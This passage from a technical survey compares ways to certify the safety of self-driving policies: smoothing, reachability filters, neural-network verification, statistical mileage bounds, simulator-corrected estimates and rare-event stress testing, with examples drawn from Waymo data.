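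Confidence in the search bound falls as the number of states an attacker could affect grows. Each such state has its own 5% chance of error, and Wu and colleagues multiply the chances of being right, so confidence in the whole bound is below 50% after 14 states. They argue that attackers can usually disturb only a few steps. A more dependable fix is to allow a much smaller chance of error at each state. A chance of 1 in 100,000 would keep the overall confidence at 99% for 1,000 states, and would need only about four times as many noisy samples for the same precision.

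*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of performance that smoothing causes. Earlier methods mostly trained policies on noisy observations without directly training for a good certificate. CAMP trains the policy to widen the gap between the values of its best and second-best actions, so that a small disturbance is less likely to change its choice. A second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the value estimates from drifting too high. CAMP achieved certified average returns up to twice those of the baselines. It applies to policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, and it still computes the certificate with the formula of Kumar and colleagues.

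None of these guarantees covers the behaviour of other drivers. In Highway, the attacker can make a car appear half a metre closer than it is, but cannot make that car brake or change lanes. CROP's search assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the other vehicles always respond in the same way. Smoothing is also hard to extend to real traffic. Its proof requires the developer to add noise, which is possible for the car's own sensors but not for another driver's steering.

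### States from which the car can stay safe

Reachability analysis deals with other drivers directly. It treats their actions as disturbances within stated limits, and computes the states from which the car can stay safe whatever they do. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative in a crash, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle minus the minimum allowed. If $f(s,a,d)$ is the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $d$, the lowest margin that the car can guarantee satisfies

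$$V(s)=\min\Big(g(s),\;\max_a\min_d V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big).$$

A computer can start with $V=g$ and apply this rule until the values stop changing. The safe set contains every state where $V$ is at least zero. From any state in this set, some action keeps the car in the set under every permitted disturbance, so the car can stay safe indefinitely.

The calculation is short for one car following another. Suppose both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the policy's car can always brake at 6 m/s². At those rates, the car in front stops in 39 metres and the policy's car in 52, so a gap of 13 metres is enough if the policy's car reacts at once. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 2.5 metres to the required gap. A safety filter would let the learned policy drive freely at larger gaps, and would apply the brakes whenever the next step could bring the gap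 below the limit.

The result depends heavily on what the other driver may do. Raising the front car's braking limit to 10 m/s² increases the necessary gap from 13 to 21 metres. If a car in the next lane may also cut in five metres ahead and then brake at 8 m/s², no following distance is enough at 25 m/s. The policy's car would have to slow to about 15 m/s whenever another car was alongside. Real drivers can cut in and brake like this but seldom do, and a car that always allowed for it would be very slow in traffic.

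Exact calculation also becomes impossible as the number of vehicles grows. With 50 grid points per dimension, a five-dimensional model has about 300 million states. Adding one more vehicle, described by two coordinates, a speed and a heading, raises this to about 2,000 trillion. In practice, exact grid methods work up to about five or six dimensions.

In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) use adversarial training to get past this limit. They train two policies together, a fallback policy to keep a vehicle safe and an adversary to choose the most harmful disturbance within the stated bounds. They test the method on a five-dimensional model of a racing car, which is small enough to compare the learned policy with an exact solution computed on a grid.

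The learned policy alone carries no guarantee, because its adversary may have missed some failures. The guarantee comes from a filter that runs while the car drives. Before accepting an action, the filter computes a set containing every state the car could reach, under any permitted disturbance, if it took that action and then followed the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the set contains no failures. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. A badly trained fallback makes the filter intervene more often, but cannot make it accept an unsafe action, provided the set is computed correctly and the car starts from a state that passes the check. This seems a better use of adversarial training than treating its final score as a bound.

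The filter still needs a model of how the world moves. When no equation for $f$ is available, data-driven methods estimate the reachable states from recorded trajectories. One approach assumes that the motion has a known mathematical form with limited noise, keeps every model that fits the recordings, and computes a region containing every state those models could reach. The region covers every trajectory if these assumptions hold. Another approach fits a region to some trajectories and checks it against new ones. If 460 new trajectories all stay inside, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of trajectories from the same source leave the region. This approach assumes much less about the motion, but its guarantee covers only nearly every trajectory and doesn't extend to drivers unlike those in the recordings.

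### Enclosing everything a neural controller can do

Reachability calculations usually search for the best safe action, whereas formal verification checks whether a finished controller can ever fail in a given model. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every output the network could produce for them. It then computes a set that contains every state that could follow, and repeats the process for each time step. If none of these sets includes a crash state, this proves that no trajectory from the starting set leads to a crash in the model.

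Suppose that at each step a controller corrects 20% of the car's distance from the lane centre, while wind can push the car up to 5 cm sideways. If the car starts within 25 cm of the centre, then after one step it is still within $0.8\times25+5=25$ cm, so it always stays within 25 cm. A verifier that treats the position and the correction as separate ranges would have to allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so its limit after one step would be $1.2\times25+5=35$ cm. After ten steps the limit would be 2.8 metres, and the proof would fail even though the car is safe.

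Much of the work on verification is about tracking such connections inside a neural network, where thousands of quantities depend on each other. The verifier can also split the starting set into pieces and check each separately, but dividing four quantities into ten pieces each already requires 10,000 runs. Sinha and colleagues turned to their own method partly because exact verification is NP-hard in general and takes a lot of computation even for small networks.

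The best-known driving example is a 2020 case study by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*. They used two learning algorithms to train a dozen networks to steer a small model car through a corridor using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They then tried to prove that the car would take a right-angle turn without hitting a wall. The verification tools of the time could handle about 40 lidar beams, far fewer than the 1,081 in a typical scan.

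Ivanov and colleagues also drove the physical car. Networks that passed verification tended to drive safely where the real corridor resembled the model. But the real lidar also produced faulty readings, and the team identified patterns in these faults that later training methods could use. The study supports verification as evidence about real driving, but only where the model is close to reality. A corridor is also much easier to drive than a road because its walls do not react to the car.

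### Which guarantees matter in traffic

The four families have different strengths, and the largest problems they can handle are often those least like traffic.

| Method | What it covers | Problem size | Why the bound is loose | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein training | Changes to the data that are small on average | Images, if the network is smooth | The penalty must exceed the curvature of the loss | Possible in principle, but crashes break the smoothness |
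| Randomized smoothing | Small errors in observations | Images, with a policy of any size | The noise needed grows with trip length | Not covered |
| Reachability | Every disturbance within stated limits | Five or six dimensions exactly, more with a learned fallback | Permitted drivers are more hostile than real ones | Covered, for a few vehicles |
| Formal verification | Every trajectory of a model | About 40 lidar beams in 2020 | Enclosures grow at each step | Covered only if the model includes them |

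Smoothing is the most practical choice for a developer worried about faulty or manipulated sensors, because it works with large networks and needs no model of the road. Reachability is the most relevant method for cut-ins and sudden braking. The two can also be combined. For example, if the developer knows that measured distances are wrong by at most half a metre, the safety filter can add half a metre to every gap it requires.

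A safety filter does not guarantee a high return, though, because a car that never moves also passes. Such a car earns no reward for progress under ADV-0's reward function, so the safety proof alone would support a lower bound of around zero. To certify a higher bound, a developer would have to show that the filter still lets the policy complete its route, which may be impossible in dense traffic if the permitted drivers are very hostile.

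The limits on other drivers are the weakest part of the argument, since some people do brake harder or cut in closer than any reasonable limit allows. The developer can still bound the crash rate using how often this happens. If the filter prevents every crash while other drivers stay within the limits, the car can crash only on trips where somebody exceeds them. If that happens on at most one trip in 1,000, at most one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash. Wider limits make such trips rarer but force the car to drive more cautiously. The proof doesn't establish how often drivers exceed the limits, so the developer has to measure this in real traffic around the car that will use the filter.

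## Bounds drawn from samples of the real world

A developer can measure the policy itself instead of measuring how other drivers behave. The developer trains the policy by any method, freezes the network's weights, runs it on a fresh random sample of real trips, and computes a bound from the results. The proof doesn't depend on the adversary, the traffic prior, or the simulator. Adversarial training may improve the policy and so raise the bound, but any other policy with the same test results would get the same bound.

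Because the trips are real, the developer no longer needs the containment assumption, but must instead assume that the test trips are drawn independently from the same distribution as the trips the bound covers.

### The 3/n rule

If a policy fails on a fraction $p$ of trips, it gets through $n$ independent trips without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. After a test with no failures, the developer can rule out every $p$ that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value is

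$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy has no failures in 300 trips, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit after $n$ trips without a failure is $4.6/n$. A test with failures still gives a weaker bound. At 95% confidence, the limit is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two.

Return can be bounded in a similar way if it has known limits. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the expected return is at least

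$$\bar J-R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

with confidence $1-\alpha$, where $\bar J$ is the average return over the $n$ trips and $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. For example, suppose returns lie between −10 and 60 points, and 1,000 real trips average 46. The bound at 99% confidence is $46-70\times0.048$, or 42.6 points. This is a useful number, unlike the vacuous bound from the ADV-0 formula.

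The developer has to choose the policy before seeing the test results. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 100 trips each and publishes the 3% limit for one that had no failures. If every version actually fails on 4% of trips, there is a 29% chance that at least one passes and the developer publishes a false bound, instead of the 5% allowed. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 versions, which doubles the limit to $6/n$. Retraining the policy on its failures and testing it again on the same trips also invalidates the bound, because the policy now depends on those trips.

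### How many miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to miles instead of trips. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

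The current figure is similar. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, put the US rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026 in its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026*. At that rate, the 3/n rule requires 294 million miles without a death, and a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 465 million. NHTSA (2026) put the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10, which would require 272 million miles without a death.

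A fleet is likely to drive these distances without a death only if it is much safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as humans has only a 5% chance of driving 294 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% at half the human fatality rate and 74% at a tenth of it, so even a policy much safer than human drivers can fail the test by chance.

Smaller improvements are harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a fatality rate 20% below the human one, which would take their 100 cars about 500 years. They also point out that the human rate keeps changing. It fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a long test might finish with an outdated comparison.

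Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. A fleet could show that it matched the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, and the rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before a car went on sale could not demonstrate its safety in terms of deaths, and recommended combining test driving with other methods, including simulation and pilot studies.

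Pre-release tests almost always have a trained operator ready to take control. If the operator brakes, the developer has to work out whether the car would have crashed without help. Using a simulator to decide this makes the bound depend on the simulator again. Counting every intervention as a failure avoids this, but it raises the bound on the failure rate, since some interventions are unnecessary.

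### What counts as an independent trial

Kalra and Paddock's formula treats each mile as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. Real miles share weather, roads and software, so a single fault can affect many of them at once.

Suppose a policy fails on every trip in dense fog, and one day in 100 is foggy. Its true failure rate is 1%. If the developer runs 1,000 trips a day for ten days, there is a 90% chance that none of the days is foggy. The developer would then see 10,000 successes and calculate an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, about 30 times too low. If the developer counts days as the trials instead, $n$ is only 10, and the upper limit is failure on 26% of days. Adding more cars on the same ten days wouldn't lower this limit much.

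The trials also have to be a fair sample of the trips that the bound covers. If the operator suspends service in heavy rain, the results cover only trips in the weather it accepts. This restriction is valid if the developer states it with the bound and the operator keeps to it. A developer could draw the test trips at random from all ride requests over a full year, which would also spread them over many days and streets.

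### Certifying a policy on the environments that trained it

Fresh trials can be expensive, so a developer may want to use the same ones for training and for the certificate. This risks overfitting, where a policy does better on the environments it has seen than on others. PAC-Bayes control, the method of Majumdar and colleagues, allows this reuse by subtracting a penalty that grows with how much training has changed the policy.

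The developer starts with a probability distribution $Q_0$ over policies, chosen before seeing any of the environments. (The literature calls this the prior, but it has nothing to do with the traffic prior.) Training on $N$ independently sampled environments produces a new distribution $Q$, and the robot draws its policy from $Q$. If $\hat c$ is the average failure rate on the training environments, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the true failure rate is at most

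$$\hat c+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

The developer chose both distributions, so a computer can calculate the divergence between them exactly. If training barely moves $Q$ from its starting point, the policies cannot have memorised much about the environments, and the penalty is small.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot crossing an area with 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles. The robot measured distances in 20 directions and steered with one of 50 simple rules. With $Q_0$ giving each rule the same probability, the divergence is at most $\ln 50$, or 3.9. The square-root term is therefore between 19 and 24 percentage points for 100 environments at 99% confidence, and between 2.2 and 2.6 points for 10,000. For their published guarantees, Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter version of the inequality. They then estimated the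 actual success rates in 100,000 simulated environments:

| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

For 100 environments, the guarantee is 9 points below the measured rate. That is a good result because the developer uses the same set for training and for the certificate, while a separate test on 100 new environments with 91 successes would also certify only about 82%.

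The penalty is larger for more flexible policies. When the robot could adjust ten steering weights freely, the measured rate after training on 100 environments rose to 92.5%, but the guarantee fell to 77.6%. A neural network that controlled a robot arm's grasp had a guarantee of 70.6% from 2,000 training objects and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. Used as a fresh test, those 1,000 objects alone would support a guarantee of about 79%. For large driving networks, a fresh test is probably better, and its bound also applies to a single fixed policy.

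Majumdar and colleagues tried out their extension to shifted test distributions by training the robot among mostly small obstacles, then testing it among obstacles that were on average 11 cm larger in radius. The KL divergence from the test distribution to the training distribution was 0.0819 nats. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate for any distribution within that divergence was 80.3%, and the measured success rate among the larger obstacles was about 91.8%.

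Without an allowance for the shift, 5,000 environments gave a guarantee of 93.0%. The allowance lowered it by about 13 points, although the larger obstacles lowered the measured rate by only about 3. More data would not help much, since the guarantee would stay near 83% even with unlimited environments. The extension also requires a known limit on the divergence, which Majumdar and colleagues could calculate only because they had designed both distributions.

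All the environments in these examples were simulated, so the guarantees cover new environments from the same simulator. The proof does not require simulation, however. Majumdar and colleagues suggest running the policies on real hardware for tasks such as grasping, where failures do little harm. For driving, this would mean testing many unfinished policies on public roads, which is hardly acceptable.

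### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Simulated trips can also make a real test more precise. SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. Here the predictions are simulated trials and the measurements are real ones.

The developer samples $n+N$ real situations and recreates each in simulation. In $n$ of them, chosen at random, the developer also runs the real robot. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in situation $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one. In its simplest form, the estimate is

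$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The first term is the simulator's average result over the situations without a real trial. The second is the simulator's average error over the situations with both a simulated and a real result. If the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount on average in both groups, the two errors cancel. The estimate is then correct on average even if the simulator is poor, though a poor simulator makes it less precise.

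Suppose a car succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated scenes. In 100 further scenes with both a simulated and a real trial, it succeeds 88 times in simulation and 80 times on the road. The correction is −8 points, so the estimate is 82%. Its precision depends on whether the simulated and real failures occur in the same scenes, as these two invented simulators show:

| Result in the 100 paired scenes | Simulator A | Simulator B |
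|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 80 | 70 |
| Success only in simulation | 8 | 18 |
| Success only on the road | 0 | 10 |
| Failure in both | 12 | 2 |
| Typical sampling error of the estimate | 2.7 points | 5.2 points |

The 100 real trials alone would give an estimate of 80% with a typical error of 4.0 points. Adding simulator A makes the estimate as precise as one from more than 200 real trials. Adding simulator B makes it less precise than the estimate from the real trials alone, although both simulators have the same overall success rate. In general, simulation helps only if the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary less than the real scores do.

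Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They gave partial scores to partly successful attempts and computed confidence intervals with a method that is valid for any number of trials. They first measured how well a policy trained to pick up a tomato handled other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. SureSim saved over 25% of the hardware work needed to get an interval that narrow without simulation. For a second, more general policy, it saved over 20%.

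The saving disappeared when Badithela and colleagues evaluated the second policy without the hardest of its four starting positions, whose difficulty the simulator had predicted correctly. Across the other three, simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated (about −0.05), and none of the SureSim variants did better than the real trials alone. The same simulator can therefore help under some conditions but not others, and only paired trials can show whether it does.

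The guarantee also requires that the paired situations and the extra simulated ones come from the same distribution. In the robot experiments, the extra objects came from a public library of 3D models, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. If the library's objects are easier to grasp than the paired ones, the paired trials cannot correct for the difference. A driving company could better meet this requirement by drawing both groups of scenes from its own recordings.

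SureSim is still subject to the 3/n rule for rare crashes. Suppose a developer wants to show that a car crashes on fewer than one trip in a million. Even if the simulator runs billions of trips, the paired trials have to rule out real crashes that the simulator misses. If no such crash appears in $n$ paired trips, the rate of missed crashes is below $3/n$, so the developer still needs three million real trips.

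### A related method for driving logs

Badithela and colleagues also describe a method for self-driving cars that combines simulation with recorded road data through control variates. A control variate is a quantity with a well-known average that tends to rise and fall with the quantity of interest. Here it is the simulated score:

$$\hat\mu=\bar Y-\lambda\big(\bar f_{\text{paired}}-\bar f_{\text{all}}\big).$$

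If the simulated scores in the paired scenes are above the simulator's overall average, those scenes were probably easy, so the formula lowers its estimate of the average real score. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the size of this correction. At $\lambda=1$, the estimate is nearly the same as SureSim's, and at $\lambda=0$ it ignores the simulator. With the best $\lambda$ and unlimited simulation, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the number of real trials needed, and a correlation near zero would leave that number almost unchanged.

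The developer has to estimate the correlation and the variance from the same few real trials. If the estimated variance is too low, the confidence interval is too narrow. Badithela and colleagues therefore do not claim that the method has a valid guarantee for a limited number of trials. They tested it by treating one simulator as the real world and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. Adding simulated trials could lower the share of intervals that contained the true value.

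The intervals also widen quickly at high confidence because they rely on Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes very little about the shape of the distribution. The half-width is about 3.2 times the standard error at 90% confidence and 10 times at 99%. In the same test, control variates beat real trials alone at 90% confidence but lost their advantage at higher levels, while SureSim did not. Control variates are useful for estimating how well a car drives, but a certificate needs a method with a guaranteed error rate.

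### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis have now driven distances that Kalra and Paddock thought impossible to cover before release. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Regardless of fault, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

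These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had about 185. If the human benchmark is exact and crashes are independent, the true reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%, allowing for sampling error. The benchmark is harder to get right than Waymo's crash count, because human drivers don't report all their crashes and drive a different mix of streets.

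An independent comparison also favours Waymo, by a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human ones, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

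This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where they operate. The mileage is only just becoming large enough to draw useful conclusions about deaths. Even if there had been no deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the 3/n upper limit would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the current national rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes fast rural roads and motorcycles.

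In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The ban and the crash record are consistent. Nobody was hurt in the incidents, so they don't count as injury crashes, and Waymo could repeat them often without changing its 82% figure. Waymo compared its cars only with human benchmarks for surface streets in an earlier version of its analysis, with data through December 2025, so that comparison does not cover freeways.

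Even a situation that always caused an injury crash could have little effect on the average. If it came up once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 27 times, and those 27 crashes would lower the reduction only from 82% to 79%. To bound the failure rate in that situation, the developer has to count encounters instead of miles, and 27 encounters without a failure would only show that the rate is below about 11%. A fleet may never encounter rarer situations, so the developer has to create them on a test track or in simulation.

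Waymo presents its record as "retrospective validation" rather than as a certificate. It says it judges whether its system is ready through a separate safety case, which is a structured argument supported by several kinds of evidence.

### Software updates and new cities

A fleet's total mileage usually combines many software versions, but a bound on the current version can count only trips driven with that version. Waymo's total was over 220 million miles through March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and over 270 million through June, an increase of about 50 million miles in three months.

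A version that stayed in use for three months at that pace would drive about 50 million miles, which could give a useful bound on injury crashes. At Waymo's average rate it would have about 34 such crashes, which would put its true rate below a quarter of the human benchmark with 95% confidence. For deaths, 50 million miles without one would only give an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles, about six times the national rate. A company that updates its software every few weeks would get even weaker bounds for each version. These bounds are also available only after the version has carried passengers for months, so the company has to justify releasing it some other way.

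The 3/n rule does not cover the assumption that a version with small changes performs much like the last one. That assumption is reasonable, and a long series of safe updates supports it, but it is a judgement about the company's engineering. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by running both versions on the same recorded scenes and examining every difference, though log replay limits what this comparison can show.

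A new city changes the distribution of trips even if the software stays the same. Claims Journal reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The overall reduction of 68% therefore depends on how much the cars drove in each city, and it would change if Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco.

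More miles in the existing cities add little evidence about the next one, because each city counts as a single trial. If five cities chosen at random had all gone well, the exact form of the 3/n bound, needed because $n$ is so small, would still allow up to 45% of similar cities to go badly. Companies also choose their cities, often for good weather and wide roads, so the first few are probably easier than average. Quartz notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. An operator entering a new city can start with a small fleet and expand as local evidence accumulates, which limits the harm if the record from earlier cities does not apply.

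## How stress testing differs from a certificate

Developers also use simulation to look for failures that are too rare for a fleet to encounter. Stress testing searches for situations where a system fails, but doesn't estimate how often they occur. If the search finds a crash, by whatever method, then the policy can crash, at least in the simulator. Finding no crash proves very little, because the search may have missed the situations where the policy fails.

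### Random draws and search steps

If a developer simulates 1,000 trips drawn at random from a traffic model and sees no failure, then by the 3/n rule, the failure rate in that model's traffic is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If a search program runs 1,000 simulations, choosing each one based on the last, and also sees no failure, this does not establish a limit on the failure rate, because the situations it chose are not a random sample of the model's traffic and may all be similar.

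Suppose a policy has two faults. It crashes when another car cuts in less than four metres ahead, which happens on one trip in 100,000, and it fails to see cyclists against a low sun, which matters on one trip in 200. A search that keeps shortening the cut-in gap will reach four metres within a few dozen runs, whereas 1,000 random trips have only a 1% chance of including such a cut-in. But the search never changes the sun's position, so it cannot find the second fault. The random trips have a more than 99% chance of revealing it.

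A search that finds no failures proves a policy safe if it covers every case. In a simulator without randomness, a developer could run all combinations of 20 speeds, 20 gaps and 10 braking rates, and passing all 4,000 runs would prove the policy safe in those situations. Extending the proof to the values in between requires a limit on how quickly the outcome can change as they vary. Adding six more quantities with ten values each raises the number of runs to four billion. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) seriously doubt claims of coverage because there are so many combinations.

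Stress testing can put a lower limit on the failure rate. If the failing situations it has found have a total probability of one in 100,000 under the traffic model, the policy's failure rate in that traffic is at least one in 100,000. A safety certificate must put an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any policy will crash if the surrounding traffic behaves strangely enough, so a plain search for crashes can return absurd ones. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) sets up the search as a Markov decision process, like the one used to train a driving policy, except that the learner controls the environment and the system under test stays fixed.

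At each step the learner picks a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's sudden acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. Its score for the step is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances score lower. If the trip ends without a failure, the learner loses a large number of points. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing trip with the highest total score is the most likely one. For example, a crash that needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9, which is higher than the −9.0 for a crash that needs three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 20 each. The learner only needs to run the system and observe the result, so the method works on software whose internals are secret.

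Lee tested a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system this way, looking for the most likely near mid-air collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving and compared two search algorithms. Deep reinforcement learning searched more efficiently than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of choices, and found failures that were more likely to occur.

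The most likely failing trip may not belong to the most common type of failure. Suppose one type can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while another has 500 variants, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The search returns the first type, although the second is 50 times as common. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report two further problems. The search tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid, and it repeatedly finds the same types. The researchers added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a larger and more varied set of failures.

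### Generators of dangerous traffic

Other stress tests start from a recorded scene and change one vehicle's behavior. Some adjust the vehicle's path step by step, keeping changes that make the outcome worse. Others, including CAT and ADV-0, select a harmful path from those that a traffic prior proposes. These methods serve as stress tests if the driving policy stops learning.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares eight such generators against the same trained policy:

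| Source of the other vehicle's path | Scenes with a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| GOOSE | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Recorded traffic, unchanged | 16.8% | 51.7 |
| KING | 21.3% | 49.3 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 29.0% | 45.1 |
| SAGE | 35.4% | 42.9 |
| CAT | 36.8% | 42.3 |
| SEAL | 37.6% | 42.0 |
| ADV-0 | 40.7% | 39.1 |
| Hand-written rule | 69.6% | 24.9 |

The policy is the same in every row, but its crash rate ranges from 14% to 70%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the policy. A developer who tried only GOOSE would have seen fewer crashes than in unchanged traffic and might have concluded that the policy withstands attacks.

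The 16.8% from replayed traffic is not a crash rate on the road either. At 50 km/h, crashing in 16.8% of nine-second scenes would mean a crash roughly every 750 metres, about 33,000 times the human rate in San Francisco. The policy is certainly poor, but some of the crashes are due to the test, because many of the scenes are busy and replayed cars do not react to the policy's car. A standard car-following rule crashed in 19.0% of the same scenes, which also suggests that the test is partly responsible.

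The 40.7% is even further from a road crash rate because ADV-0 attacks in every scene. Converting it would require knowing how often real drivers behave like that, which the experiment doesn't measure. If they did so in one scene in 10,000, these attacks would cause crashes in about 0.004% of scenes. If they did so in one scene in a million, the figure would be about 0.00004%. The experiment's figures are still useful for comparing policies if each policy faces the same scenes and an equally strong attacker.

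### Scenario suites

A scenario suite is a fixed list of tests, usually with a pass mark for each. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, contains one. For example, if a car cuts in ahead of an automated vehicle that is travelling 60 km/h faster, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision when there are more than 1.64 seconds to impact. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, the limit is 0.71 seconds. These limits allow the vehicle 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

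A suite can also come from recordings. The ADV-0 paper selects real scenes with features such as a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, very hard braking or an unusual path. When the other vehicles could react, policies trained on replayed traffic had near misses in about 90% of these scenes, compared with 63% for policies trained with ADV-0. Because the scenes were chosen for their danger, these percentages can compare policies but cannot measure how often near misses happen on the road.

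A fixed test suite makes results easy to repeat and compare. O'Kelly and colleagues consider fixed tests well suited to seat belts and airbags but less effective for complex driving software. The developer knows the tests in advance and can tune the software to pass them, and a pass shows little about situations the tests don't cover.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Rare-event simulation combines parts of stress testing and random sampling. The developer makes dangerous situations common in the simulator, then corrects the results for having done so. Let $P$ be the traffic model and $Q$ the altered distribution from which the developer samples. With $N$ simulated trips $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the estimated failure rate is

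$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

where $F$ is 1 for a failed trip and 0 for any other. The ratio $P/Q$ is the trip's weight. If a situation is 500 times as common in the simulator as in the traffic model, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. This method is known as importance sampling.

Suppose cut-ins happen on one trip in 1,000 in the traffic model, and the policy crashes on 10% of those trips and on no others. The true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would contain about one crash, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If the developer puts a cut-in into half of the simulations, about 500 of the 10,000 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, so the estimate is $500\times0.002/10{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. Its typical error is about 4%. Ordinary sampling would need some five million simulations to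 be that precise. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives a similar figure of 10 million ordinary samples to measure a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 1%.

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a whole driving system on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. They learned a model of human drivers from videos of real traffic there, and put five of these simulated drivers around the car under test. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set threshold. To find a good $Q$, they simulated a batch of trips, shifted the distribution towards the most dangerous ones and repeated. In trips drawn from the final distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

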